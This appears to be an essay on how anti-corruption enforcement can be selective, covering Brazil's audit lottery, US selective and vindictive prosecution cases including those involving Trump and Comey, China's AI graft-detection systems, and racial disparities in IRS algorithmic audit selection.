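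An enforcer that relies on a lottery cannot act on a good tip unless it has some other way to open a case. This limitation mattered fairly little in Brazil's municipalities, because auditors found at least one corrupt violation in 73 per cent of the places Ferraz and Finan studied. Where offences are rare, most random audits would find nothing. Random selection is also a poor way to find a few enormous thefts. A lottery of small towns would not have uncovered the Petrobras cartel, which investigators found by following money changers.

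An enforcer could follow leads in most cases and choose the rest at random to check whether the leads are biased. The random share would have to be large, because if rivals made up a tenth of officials, 20 random investigations would include only about two of them, too few to tell whether rivals offend more than others. Brazil's lottery could support such comparisons because it ran for over a decade. Watching the draw also persuaded suspicious parties that it was fair. If a computer made the draw, cryptographic proof could do the same.

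### From lottery to risk scores

In August 2015, under Rousseff, the comptroller replaced the programme. CGU's *Portaria nº 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015) repealed the 2003 order and allowed selection by public lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix", a set of indicators meant to show where federal money was most at risk. The new order let one official, the federal secretary of internal control, set the pool, the number of audits and the method for each round. Regional offices could vary what auditors examined in each place.

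Lotteries did not stop at once. A local news report, *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de fiscalização de repasses*, describes plans to draw 45 places per round by lottery, including four state capitals, alongside a matrix of 12 indicators. The comptroller (CGU) was still drawing municipalities in 2016, according to its *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016*.

Auditing by risk score should find more corruption per audit than a lottery, but whoever chooses the indicators influences who is audited. The risk matrix included economic and social development among its indicators. Poor municipalities in Brazil's north-east tend to support the Workers' Party, so giving poverty more weight would send more auditors to the party's voters without using an openly political criterion. The 2015 order required the comptroller to publish the matrix, which gives outsiders a chance to notice such a bias.

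The office has since moved further towards data analysis. Nascimento, writing from within the office, proposed ranking municipalities by 33 indicators and tested the method on the state of Sergipe. The office also has a software robot called Alice, which sends out flags. CGU planning documents include sharing these flags with federal managers, states and municipalities, which would make it harder for the comptroller to suppress one. In 2025 the office audited 374 municipalities and published 637 reports, according to CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025*.

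The main conflict is now over publication. In November 2026, six directors and a secretary left their posts at the comptroller's office over delays in releasing audit reports (Ramalho, *CGU vive crise por falta de transparência na fiscalização*, 2026). The delayed reports include audits of Lula's present government. The office denies withholding any reports and has given its own explanation for the delays (O Tempo, *Sete dirigentes da CGU deixam cargos em meio a impasse sobre divulgação*, 2026). The old lottery affected elections because voters heard the results before they voted. If a government can delay a report until after a vote, it can protect an ally even if the auditors chose him fairly.

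## United States v. Armstrong and the proof of selective prosecution

Researchers could test Brazil's audits for bias because a public lottery gave them a comparison group. An American defendant who believes that prosecutors chose him for his politics has to find his own comparison group. If he proves his claim, which US law calls selective prosecution, a judge can dismiss the charges even if he is guilty, because the claim concerns the prosecutors' conduct.

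The Supreme Court ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that officials could not enforce a law against one nationality only, even if the law did not mention nationality. San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all the others, about 80 people. Police then arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers who had kept their laundries open. The Court could see the unequal treatment by comparing the board's decisions on Chinese and other applicants.

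*Wayte v. United States* (1985) made the claim harder to prove. David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and had written to the government to say so. About 674,000 young men had failed to register, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others, so its targets were mostly open protesters. The Court ruled against Wayte. It required a defendant to show that a policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials chose it at least partly because of that effect. Officials' knowledge that their policy would catch protesters did not meet this standard.

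A defendant therefore has to find comparable offenders whom the government did not prosecute and show that it treated them differently for an improper reason, such as race, religion or political speech.

### Armstrong and the missing files

In April 1992 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Christopher Armstrong and several other Black men with crack cocaine and firearms offences. Federal penalties for crack were much harsher than California's, and the defence suspected that white dealers were being prosecuted in state court instead. The defence lawyers sought the prosecutors' records and submitted a list of drug cases from 1991 to support their request. Quimbee's *United States v. Armstrong* recounts that all 24 defendants in those cases were Black. The trial judge ordered the government to list similar cases from the past three years, give each defendant's race, and explain how it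 had chosen those defendants. The government refused, and the judge dismissed the charges.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the government. It held that a defendant needs some evidence of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory purpose before he can see the prosecutors' files. In a race case, that includes evidence that prosecutors could have charged people of another race but did not. The list of 24 included no such person. A defence lawyer had sworn that state courts tried many crack dealers who were not Black, but the justices dismissed this as anecdote. They suggested that the defendants could have looked for dealers of other races whom California had prosecuted and federal agents had known about.

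The chance that unbiased selection would produce 24 Black defendants out of 24 depends on the racial mix of the dealers whom federal prosecutors could have charged. If 75 per cent of those dealers were Black, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. If 90 per cent were, it would be about 8 per cent. The Court cited figures showing that more than 90 per cent of people sentenced for federal crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. But federal prosecutors had selected those people, so biased selection could have produced the same figure. A record of the dealers whom agents knew about but prosecutors did not charge would be better evidence, and the defence had requested something close to that.

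The rule is hardest to satisfy where the selection is most one-sided. In the earlier example of 1,000 officials, nobody investigated anyone outside the rival camp, so a charged rival could not show a judge a comparable offender.

Nationwide statistics did not help either. John Bass, a Black man facing a possible death sentence, relied on figures showing that the government charged Black people with capital crimes more than twice as often as white people. An appeals court ruled that he could see the government's records. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Olson, Chertoff and colleagues), the government objected that he had no evidence about similarly situated defendants, and in 2002 the Supreme Court agreed.

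The Court in *Armstrong* did not decide whether a defendant must still identify a comparable offender who was not prosecuted if prosecutors have openly admitted an improper motive. The question mattered little for decades because prosecutors rarely admit such a motive.

### The case for trusting prosecutors

The justices gave several reasons for making the claim so hard to prove. The Constitution gives the executive the job of enforcing the law, so courts presume that prosecutors act properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Judges are poorly placed to weigh the strength of one case against the government's other priorities. Inquiries into motive also delay trials, take up prosecutors' time and may reveal their strategy.

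The practical reasons are good grounds for keeping such inquiries narrow but weaker grounds for refusing them. A judge can ask for a short list of similar cases or read sensitive files privately. Judges already question prosecutors about their motives when the defence accuses them of removing jurors because of race.

The presumption of good faith depends on restraints inside the executive. The Society for the Rule of Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued in a brief supporting a defendant that the second Trump administration had eroded those restraints by replacing resistant prosecutors with loyalists, and that courts should make up for the loss. The law professor Jack Goldsmith has argued that the government cannot claim both that the president controls every prosecutor and that his grudges do not influence them.

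If hostility from the president were enough to end a case, however, a corrupt politician could protect himself by insulting the president. Requiring the defendant to identify a comparable offender who was not charged guards against this, because a defendant whom any administration would have charged will not find one.

### Vindictive prosecution

Defendants often add a second claim, vindictive prosecution, which means charging someone in retaliation for using a legal right. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that this claim comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, while selective prosecution comes from that of equal protection. The defendant can prove retaliation directly or show a "realistic likelihood" of it, in which case the government must justify its decision. He generally has to show that the government would not have charged him without the vindictive motive.

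A defendant who claims vindictive prosecution does not have to find a comparable offender who was not prosecuted. That makes the claim attractive to someone who has plenty of evidence of a grudge but no access to the government's files. It also means that a vindictive prosecution may not be selective accountability, since the government might have prosecuted everyone who did the same thing.

### Testing for bias without the files

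Researchers cannot see the cases that prosecutors declined either, so Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, looked for bias in the sentences of people they did charge. He wrote after a scandal over the George W. Bush administration's dismissal of several US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. He reasoned that a biased prosecutor will accept weaker cases against opponents than against allies, so opponents should receive lighter sentences on average.

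In a simplified example, each party has 100 corrupt officials. Ten of them deserve one year in prison, ten deserve two years, and so on up to ten years. An even-handed prosecutor charges everyone who deserves at least six years. A biased one charges opponents who deserve at least four years but allies only if they deserve at least eight.

| Prosecutor | Opponents charged | Average sentence | Allies charged | Average sentence |
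|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 50 | 8 years | 50 | 8 years |
| Biased | 70 | 7 years | 30 | 9 years |

Gordon collected new data on federal corruption prosecutions under Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton, and found evidence of bias under both. Additional evidence suggested to him that the sentences may understate the bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton.

Fixed differences in the kinds of corruption Democrats and Republicans commit can't easily explain Gordon's finding, because it held under both Bush, when Democrats were the opponents, and Clinton, when Republicans were. If one party runs more city governments, for example, its officials may take more small bribes and get shorter sentences, but that difference would not reverse when the presidency changed hands. A change in the mix of cases between the two periods could still have affected the results.

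Counting cases would have given a different answer, because Democrats were the more frequent targets under both presidents, according to Good Authority, a political science site. By that measure, Clinton's prosecutors seem to have been harder on the president's own party. Such counts have the same weakness as the 95 per cent figures from India.

The sentence test can also mislead. A prosecutor who goes after only the most powerful opponents, for the gravest crimes, could produce longer sentences for opponents and so appear to favour them. If a prosecutor charges no allies, there are no allies' sentences to compare. Sentences also depend on judges and plea deals, so they are an imperfect measure of how strong a case was. The Global Anticorruption Blog calls Gordon's evidence very strong, which seems a little generous. It is good evidence of a tendency across many cases, but it cannot establish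 that politics explains any particular case.

### The cases against Donald Trump

Trump faced four criminal cases in 2023, while he was running for president. Jack Smith, a special counsel appointed by President Joe Biden's attorney general, brought two of them, over Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election and the classified documents he kept after leaving office. Local prosecutors in Georgia and New York, both elected Democrats, brought the other two. On the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order condemning the "third-world weaponization of prosecutorial power", as quoted in the States United Democracy Center's *Sharing the Facts About Politicized Federal Prosecutions*.

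Trump's supporters have serious arguments. Smith brought charges in the election case two and a half years after the events, when Trump was the leading Republican candidate. The ABA Journal notes that Letitia James, the New York attorney general who won a civil fraud case against Trump, had run for office partly on vows about him. That comes close to picking the man first, the practice Jackson warned against.

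In the election case, Trump's lawyers cited press reports that Biden privately wanted him prosecuted. They also named politicians who had contested earlier elections, some with rival slates of electors, without being charged. Smith's office replied in the *Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Selective and Vindictive Prosecution* (Justice Department, 2023) that the indictment followed a thorough and impartial investigation. Judge Tanya Chutkan rejected Trump's motion in August 2024. She found no sign that Biden had passed his private views to the Justice Department. She also considered the earlier politicians not comparable, because the charges against Trump alleged knowing lies and obstruction, beyond contesting a result.

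The documents case offered a closer comparison. Another special counsel, Robert Hur, found evidence that Biden had wilfully kept classified material after his vice presidency, but recommended no charges because the evidence was not enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The main difference was obstruction. Biden's lawyers reported the documents they found and cooperated, whereas Smith accused Trump of hiding boxes from investigators. The Justice Department (2024) made the same point about Trump's aide and co-defendant, Walt Nauta, telling the court that Hur had described nobody with the same combination of deceitful and obstructive conduct.

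Trump's side can answer that Smith also charged him with keeping the documents, which Biden had done too. That argument has some merit, although Trump kept his after receiving a subpoena for them. Judge Aileen Cannon never decided the question, because she dismissed the case in July 2024 on the ground that she considered Smith's appointment unlawful.

The claim that Trump was selectively prosecuted seems strongest in the New York case. Federal prosecutors had looked into the same hush-money payments without charging him, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, used an unusual legal theory to turn false bookkeeping, normally a minor offence, into a felony. The trial judge rejected the claim, and in May 2024 a jury convicted Trump on all 34 counts. The verdict is evidence that he committed the offence, but the jury did not consider whether Bragg would have charged someone else for it.

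These cases did not shift power away from Trump. He won the 2024 election, and Smith dropped the federal charges because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president. A new prosecutor ended the Georgia case in November 2025.

### The cases against Trump's opponents

In the second Trump administration, some defendants could show what earlier defendants rarely could, that the president had publicly demanded charges against them. On 20 September 2025, Trump named James Comey, the FBI director he had fired in 2017, along with Letitia James and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, in a post that ended by demanding justice "NOW!!!" The US attorney in eastern Virginia had just left under pressure. Within days, his replacement, Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump, obtained an indictment of Comey for allegedly lying to Congress. In October she obtained one of James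 over a mortgage, after a referral from a federal housing official.

Both defendants asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive. Comey also argued that the government had spared Trump officials who had done comparable things, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Comey*. The Justice Department answered that he had no direct evidence of motive, only news reports, social media posts and speculation, and had named no similarly situated person, as Roll Call (2025) reported. No judge ruled on these arguments. In November 2025 Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, but she left the government free to charge the defendants again, according to Fortune (2025). Trump's documents case had ended on similar grounds.

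The Justice Department's next case against Comey concerned a photograph he posted in May 2025 of seashells arranged to read "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a North Carolina grand jury indicted Comey in April 2026 for threatening the president's life.

Comparable offenders are easier to find in Comey's case than in *Armstrong*, because the alleged crime is a public statement. *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (Zeszotarski, Fitzgerald, McDowell and colleagues, 2026) points to Jack Posobiec, a right-wing activist who posted "8646" when Biden was the 46th president and faced no investigation. The defence filing also says that after Comey's post the Secret Service briefly treated every "86 47" as a threat, but gave up because so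 many people were using the phrase.

The government replies that context sets Comey apart. It says his work prosecuting the mafia would have taught him a violent meaning of "86", and it also cites a novel he wrote. Prosecutors could distinguish almost any prominent defendant this way, since nobody else has quite the same career. Trump faced the same difficulty, because no other former president had resisted a subpoena for classified papers.

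Comey's lawyers also point to the timing. The government indicted him 348 days after the post, and they say none of the evidence it has cited dates from the ten months before the indictment. The local US attorney, Ellis Boyle, swore that he alone decided to seek charges and felt no pressure. The defence replies that the president's motive matters if officials above Boyle persuaded him to act. The court had not ruled on the motion by late October 2026.

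Two other rulings from 2026 suggest that access to the files can matter a great deal. The government wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, and he successfully challenged the deportation in court. The government then brought him back and charged him with smuggling migrants, based on a 2022 traffic stop. Judge Waverly Crenshaw found a realistic likelihood of vindictiveness and ordered the government to produce internal records. In May he dismissed the case, finding that the government would not have brought it if Abrego Garcia had not sued, according to The Standing's *Judge dismisses DOJ human-smuggling case against Abrego Garcia as vindictive prosecution* (2026). The Justice Department called the ruling "wrong and dangerous" and appealed.

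The Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group accused of defrauding its donors and making false statements to a bank, did not get that far. In August Judge Emily Marks rejected its vindictiveness claim entirely. All Rise News quotes her view that Trump's rhetoric is "(rather famously) wide-ranging" and did not show animus by the local US attorney. She accepted that a superior's motive can count, but found too little evidence connecting the president's remarks to this indictment. Any evidence of a connection is probably in the government's files.

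In November 2026 a judge dismissed charges against two former FBI officials over the bureau's investigations of Joe Biden's son Hunter. *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the judge was "deeply troubled" by the mistakes in the case and by prosecutors' haste in bringing it.

### Grand juries and the limits of losing in court

Before a federal felony case can go to trial, prosecutors usually need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens. The prosecutors present their evidence without a defence lawyer in the room and need only show probable cause. Refusals to indict used to be extremely rare. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries declined to indict in 11.

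In December 2025, two Virginia grand juries refused, a week apart, to re-indict Letitia James. In February 2026, another grand jury declined to indict Democratic members of Congress over a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders. These refusals suggest that the evidence was weak or that jurors distrusted the prosecutors.

A grand jury, like a judge, considers only the cases that prosecutors bring. If the evidence is strong, jurors will probably indict, however biased the choice of target was. If they decline, prosecutors may try again before a different grand jury.

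Protect Democracy, an advocacy group critical of the administration, keeps a public list of prosecutions and investigations it considers retaliatory. *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration* (Allen, 2026) sets out the criteria for the list. One is evidence of political interference, such as a public threat from the president or the removal of prosecutors who declined a case. Another is whether the evidence against the target is credible and whether similarly situated people receive the same treatment.

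These questions are close to the ones courts ask, but the group accepts weaker proof. When it has no direct evidence, it considers whether the target opposes the administration and whether the timing fits that opposition or a major political event. Many people oppose any president, and some political event is always near, so cases brought for legitimate reasons could meet this standard. Because the group lists only selected actions by one administration, its list cannot show whether Trump's Justice Department is more biased than its predecessors, though his public demands for charges are unusually direct evidence of motive.

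Protect Democracy reports that most of the cases it tracks have failed. In several, nobody has established that an offence took place, so these may be closer to baseless prosecution than to selective accountability. Failed cases can still help the president, because an investigation can hurt an opponent without a conviction, as in India. The more lasting gain may be control over prosecutors. Comey's lawyers say that Trump forced out the US attorney in Virginia for refusing to indict Comey, and any successor would know that.

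After losing in court, the Justice Department was seeking an indictment in late October 2026 in its third criminal case against Comey, this one involving classified information. His lawyers asked a judge to block the indictment, and the judge put off a decision (Associated Press, *U.S. judge puts off decision in Comey case*, 2026). He had doubts about the lawyers' request, and *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* (Deese, 2026) quotes him asking, "Why are we doing this?"

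## China's AI systems for detecting corrupt officials

China's discipline offices are building computer systems that search government records for signs of bribery and theft. According to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party body that runs the anti-corruption campaign, endorsed wider use of these systems in January 2026. American defendants can seldom find out whom else prosecutors suspected. The Chinese systems could give accused officials that information, but the discipline offices keep the results to themselves.

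### How the software finds a suspect

The basic method is to join records that different offices keep separately. A land registry lists the owner of a flat, a bank's records show how much a customer has saved, and a procurement office's files name the company that won a tender. These facts are suspicious only in combination, for example if the winning company sold the flat at half price to the brother-in-law of the official who awarded the tender. To find such a case, the software has to match names across the databases, link officials to their relatives and business partners, and look for mismatches, such as savings far above a salary.

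Some searches follow fixed rules, such as flagging any pension paid to someone on the register of deaths. Others use a model trained on past records in which investigators have labelled suspicious entries. The model gives similar entries a high score, and if the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a human investigator.

The threshold for flagging officials greatly affects how many guilty and innocent people are flagged. In a hypothetical province, 5,000 of 100,000 officials have committed a provable offence. A low threshold flags 80 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent, while a high one flags 40 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

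| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty officials flagged | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Innocent officials flagged | 4,750 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Guilty officials missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |

With the low threshold, somebody has to close thousands of mistaken flags and could close some sound ones too. The high threshold spares most of the innocent but misses more than half of the guilty. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) warn in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* that a false accusation of corruption does lasting damage to a person's reputation, which is a good reason to set the threshold high. But whoever sets it could choose the high threshold for a friendly department and the low one for everybody else, which would protect guilty officials in that department without anyone having to close a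 case.

### Zero Trust

Most of what outsiders know about China's best-known system, which its researchers called Zero Trust, comes from one article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (Stephen Chen, 2019) reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies had developed the system together.

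Zero Trust could compare more than 150 protected databases from central and local governments. It looked for sudden increases in savings, new cars, and bids for government contracts in the name of an official or of his family and friends. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for. Discipline officers spent many hours labelling unusual entries to train it. One researcher admitted that the system was "not very good at explaining" how it had reached a conclusion, so people had to work closely with it.

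According to Chen, the system had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Only 30 counties and cities used the system, so it caught an average of about 290 people in each over several years. The same researcher said it was right "in most cases", but the article doesn't give the number of flags, so the hit rate can't be calculated. It is also unclear how many of the 8,721 employees would have been caught by ordinary investigators anyway.

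The 30 places made up about 1 per cent of China's administrative area and were mostly poor and remote. Another researcher said the developers chose them to avoid large-scale resistance from officials, especially the most powerful ones. The developers may simply have been realistic about where they could run a trial, but as a result an embezzler in a poor county ran a risk that an equally guilty one in Beijing did not, because officials in Beijing were powerful enough to block the project.

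Even officials with little power resisted the system. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, stopped using it. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his office was one of the few still running it and was under "enormous pressure". A discipline official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi, said no government officials were willing to hand over the data, though they usually did so "with a bit of pressure". Some questioned whether the system was allowed to access the databases, since no law or regulation authorised it.

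Only Zhang described Zero Trust under his own name, and the local governments did not respond to Chen's questions. Later writers have repeated the article's figures and sometimes overstated them. Köbis and colleagues, and Transparency International's *Bribes for bias*, describe a system for a workforce of more than 60 million but do not mention that it ran in only 30 places. According to U4's *Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025), published by a Norwegian research centre, the government ended the programme to avoid resistance. But resistance was the reason for limiting the trial, and at least two places were still using the system in 2019. These later accounts add no independent evidence, and it is unclear what happened to Zero Trust after 2019.

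### Tender monitoring in Zhejiang

The evidence is better for a newer system in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, because it led to a case with a named defendant and a sentence. Feng Jiang ran financing and construction at a state asset centre in the city of Jiangshan. A discipline office detained him in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders, according to the Reuters report *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* (Chen and Woo, 2026). He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids. A court sentenced him in November to two and a half years in prison.

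According to Xiong's *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a blog post that defends the system, the software flagged the winning bid among 26 for a lighting renovation. The bid scored far above the average, though the company had no obvious advantage in qualifications or technical ability. Feng later explained that he and others had written the technical conditions so that only one product would fit, in a way "that outsiders wouldn't understand".

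Zhejiang's discipline officers build their models from past corruption cases. Lin Jinteng, one of the officers, compares each model to a sheet of filter paper that the data must pass through. When a model produces a warning, the department concerned must respond to it and report back, and staff then investigate in the usual way. Wang Rongfei, who works for a local anti-graft agency, told the state broadcaster CCTV that nobody could look at every project, and that the data gave his colleagues "useful leads".

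CCTV is also the source for the claim that AI started the case against Feng. It told his story in a documentary series about corrupt officials, and a success chosen for television cannot show how often the software is wrong. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. Figures for the system's alerts circulate online, but no official or scholarly publication appears to include them.

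Official praise for Shangyu district, also in Zhejiang, has a similar weakness. Wu and Dong (2026) report in the provincial newspaper, *Zhejiang Daily*, that the district spends more than 10 billion yuan a year on public construction but gets fewer than ten complaints a year about misconduct in it. This could mean that there is little corruption, or that people expect nothing to come of complaining. Shangyu combines standard procedures and a data platform with close supervision of intermediaries, such as the firms that inspect building sites. The provincial party school studied the district for over a year and now teaches it as an example.

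The central government wants to use the technology more widely. In February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. The agencies want AI tools to check tender documents, monitor the committees that judge bids, and flag signs of bid-rigging to disciplinary and law enforcement authorities. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026) reports that selected provinces and cities were to start in 2026.

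### DeepSeek in local offices

Zero Trust needed a national academy of scientists, but a local discipline office can now use a general-purpose language model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models that an office can run on its own computers, which keeps costs low and sensitive records on site.

Stefanie Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes two uses of DeepSeek. In March 2025 the discipline office in Suihua, a city in the north-east, used it to examine old-age subsidies and found payments to three people who had died. In the second case, DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network that used 20 shell companies, work that would have taken three months by hand. Xiong places the second case in the city of Zhengzhou.

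The Suihua case hardly needed a language model, because comparing the list of payments with the register of deaths would have found the same people. A language model is more useful for documents such as Feng's tender conditions, where the fraud was in the wording. The claim about speed is plausible, but Kam doesn't report how many innocent companies DeepSeek flagged or how long people spent checking its results.

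Cheap models also make it easier for each office to develop its own approach. Zhuang Deshui, a Peking University researcher quoted in Asia News Network's *China widens net in battle against graft, expands anti-corruption tool kit*, calls local innovations fragmented and wants a national design. Until there is one, an official's chance of being flagged will depend partly on where he works.

### Whether the systems cover senior officials

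Most of the people these systems are known to have caught are junior, which seems to be partly intentional. In *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization*, a June 2026 article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Gong says that digital tools should focus on areas such as schools, health care, pensions and social security. Gong also praises the tools for catching "micro-corruption", meaning petty graft close to ordinary people.

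Investigators have also used data analysis against at least one very senior figure. Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, was sentenced to 14 years for bribery in August 2025. Yang reports that investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and business relationships, and that associates had hidden more than 83 per cent of his illicit gains abroad. Yang describes how investigators built the case but doesn't mention a software flag that made them suspect Li, whereas in Feng's case the software found the suspect. If Li's case is typical, people still choose the senior targets and use software to collect the evidence.

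Two cases can't establish that, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the systems cover high-ranking officials. China Daily's *Discipline Inspection and Supervision*, a collection of abstracts, includes 2025 studies by Chinese researchers on flawed algorithms, unclear limits on data collection and the difficulty of getting departments to share data. None of the abstracts lists the ranks the systems cover.

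A concentration on junior officials could arise simply because there are far more of them and they handle the payments and tenders that leave records, or it could arise because senior officials are protected. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether the software searches the bank and property records of senior officials and their families, and the authorities do not appear to have published this.

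### Which databases the software searches

A system can only find offences that leave traces in the records it searches. Shi, a professor of discipline studies, proposed in a February 2026 *Guangming Daily* article, *Digital Discipline Inspection and Supervision*, that the authorities combine data on public spending, official approvals, public resources, state assets and officials' performance. Liu Yi, a scholar quoted by Yang, would add share ownership and family ties. These are proposals, and no public list shows which databases each province has combined.

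Neither Shi nor Gong mentions military records. A search of tenders would also do little to detect bribes paid for promotions. Leaving out a database can therefore protect a whole group of officials, and the omission will usually look like a technical or security decision.

Training on past cases can introduce bias even when the software searches everyone. Suppose two departments each have 1,000 officials, 100 of them corrupt. Investigators have caught 50 in the first department but only ten in the second, whose head has powerful friends. A model trained on those 60 cases will rate the first department as five times as corrupt as the second, and its ratings will direct more investigators there. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* calls this the "selective labelling problem" and gives the example of Mara, a Brazilian system trained only on civil servants who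 had already been caught.

Zero Trust and the Zhejiang models also learned from earlier cases, so any favouritism in those cases could have carried over. A fixed rule, such as the check for dead pensioners, largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whom investigators caught before.

### Who sees a flag and who may close it

Zhang Yi said that his office used Zero Trust's results only "as reference" and that people always made the final decision. Leaving the decision to people is a sensible way to protect the innocent, since many flags are mistaken, but it also lets the office ignore correct flags.

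A 2025 study by Pan Yichen and Wu Peize, in the China Daily collection, found that decisions to close leads lack sufficient norms and effective supervision. It recommends clearer standards, including on who has the authority to close a lead. The study covers leads of all kinds, which include software flags once they reach a discipline office. Discipline offices handle many more leads than cases, so even careful officers must close many leads. The commissions do not appear to publish how many leads came from software, or what happened to them.

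It is also unclear who can see a flag before anyone opens a case. One of Zero Trust's computer scientists said that a superior could contact the flagged person and help him avoid "further, bigger mistakes". Zhang likewise described the aim as saving officials at an early stage of corruption. Early warnings may well prevent serious crimes, but a warned official knows that his superior has evidence against him, which gives the superior leverage. Chen reports no case of anyone using a flag as leverage, though an outsider would be unlikely to hear of one.

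A permanent record of every flag would make it harder for a county officer to bury a case against a friend, because his superiors could check the record. Gong wants the data to be traceable in this way. The record would also give those superiors a list of officials who had escaped punishment, whose cases they could reopen.

### Restraint on officials, control from above

Xiong argues that Western critics misunderstand these systems, which monitor people in power rather than ordinary citizens. Officials' resistance to Zero Trust is good evidence for part of this argument, since they would probably not have switched off a system that did not threaten them. Feng also said he had worried about the data his actions would leave behind. Pensioners and honest bidders benefit when the software stops a local official from cheating them, whatever its effect on politics in Beijing.

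The restraint seems to work only downwards. The discipline commissions follow the party's own regulations (Zhong, 2026). Gong writes that the system must be under the party's "centralized and unified leadership" and help to keep the party in power for the long term, and that the algorithms' rules should include the party's political requirements. If those requirements include loyalty, as they do in the party's ordinary discipline work, the software could flag disloyalty as well as theft. Kam concludes that aligning AI with the party's norms could centralise power while making the campaign more efficient.

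The systems can restrain most officials and still increase the leadership's power. A provincial boss is less able to hide his clients' offences if the central leadership can search the records itself. But none of the published descriptions mentions a way for anyone outside the party to start a search of the central leaders' own records, or to find out if someone blocked one.

Chinese experts recognise the danger of misuse. Yang Weidong, a law professor quoted in Yang's article, wants clear limits on how the authorities use the technology and strict compliance with the law on personal information. Gong calls for audits of the algorithms to guard against bias and abuse of power, but doesn't propose an independent auditor. The campaign's record is discouraging, because secrecy has increased under Xi, according to China Leadership Monitor, a US journal on Chinese politics.

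Publishing the flags would be a stronger check. Köbis and colleagues cite Dozorro, a Ukrainian portal that uses AI to find risky public tenders and publishes them. If Zhejiang did the same, outsiders could ask why one suspicious tender led to an arrest and another did not, though they might not get an answer. In Brazil, a bot called Rosie tweeted suspicious expense claims by members of Congress, but according to U4 the evidence was often too thin for prosecutors to open a case. Public interest faded, and the bot is no longer active.

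## Tax audits chosen by algorithm in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, also uses software to decide whom to examine, but outsiders know far more about the results than they do in China. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The eight researchers, including one from the IRS and one from the Treasury, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record taxpayers' race.

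Most of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. About a fifth of taxpayers claim the credit, but they face roughly 40 per cent of audits of individuals. The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by post. In about two-thirds of them it holds back the refund until the audit is over, and a claimant who doesn't reply usually loses the money.

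A program called the Dependent Database picks about three-quarters of the claimants the IRS audits, and no human examiner reviews its choices. The program applies fixed rules and risk scores to the tax return and other government records, such as child custody decisions.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

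odds of being Black = odds in the whole population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common a name or address is among Black people and among others. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people, their surname twice as common and an address in their neighbourhood three times as common. Together these multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 24. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the probability rises from 12 to about 77 per cent.

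The formula treats the three clues as independent, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked its probabilities against the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers had stated when registering to vote, and found them reasonably accurate.

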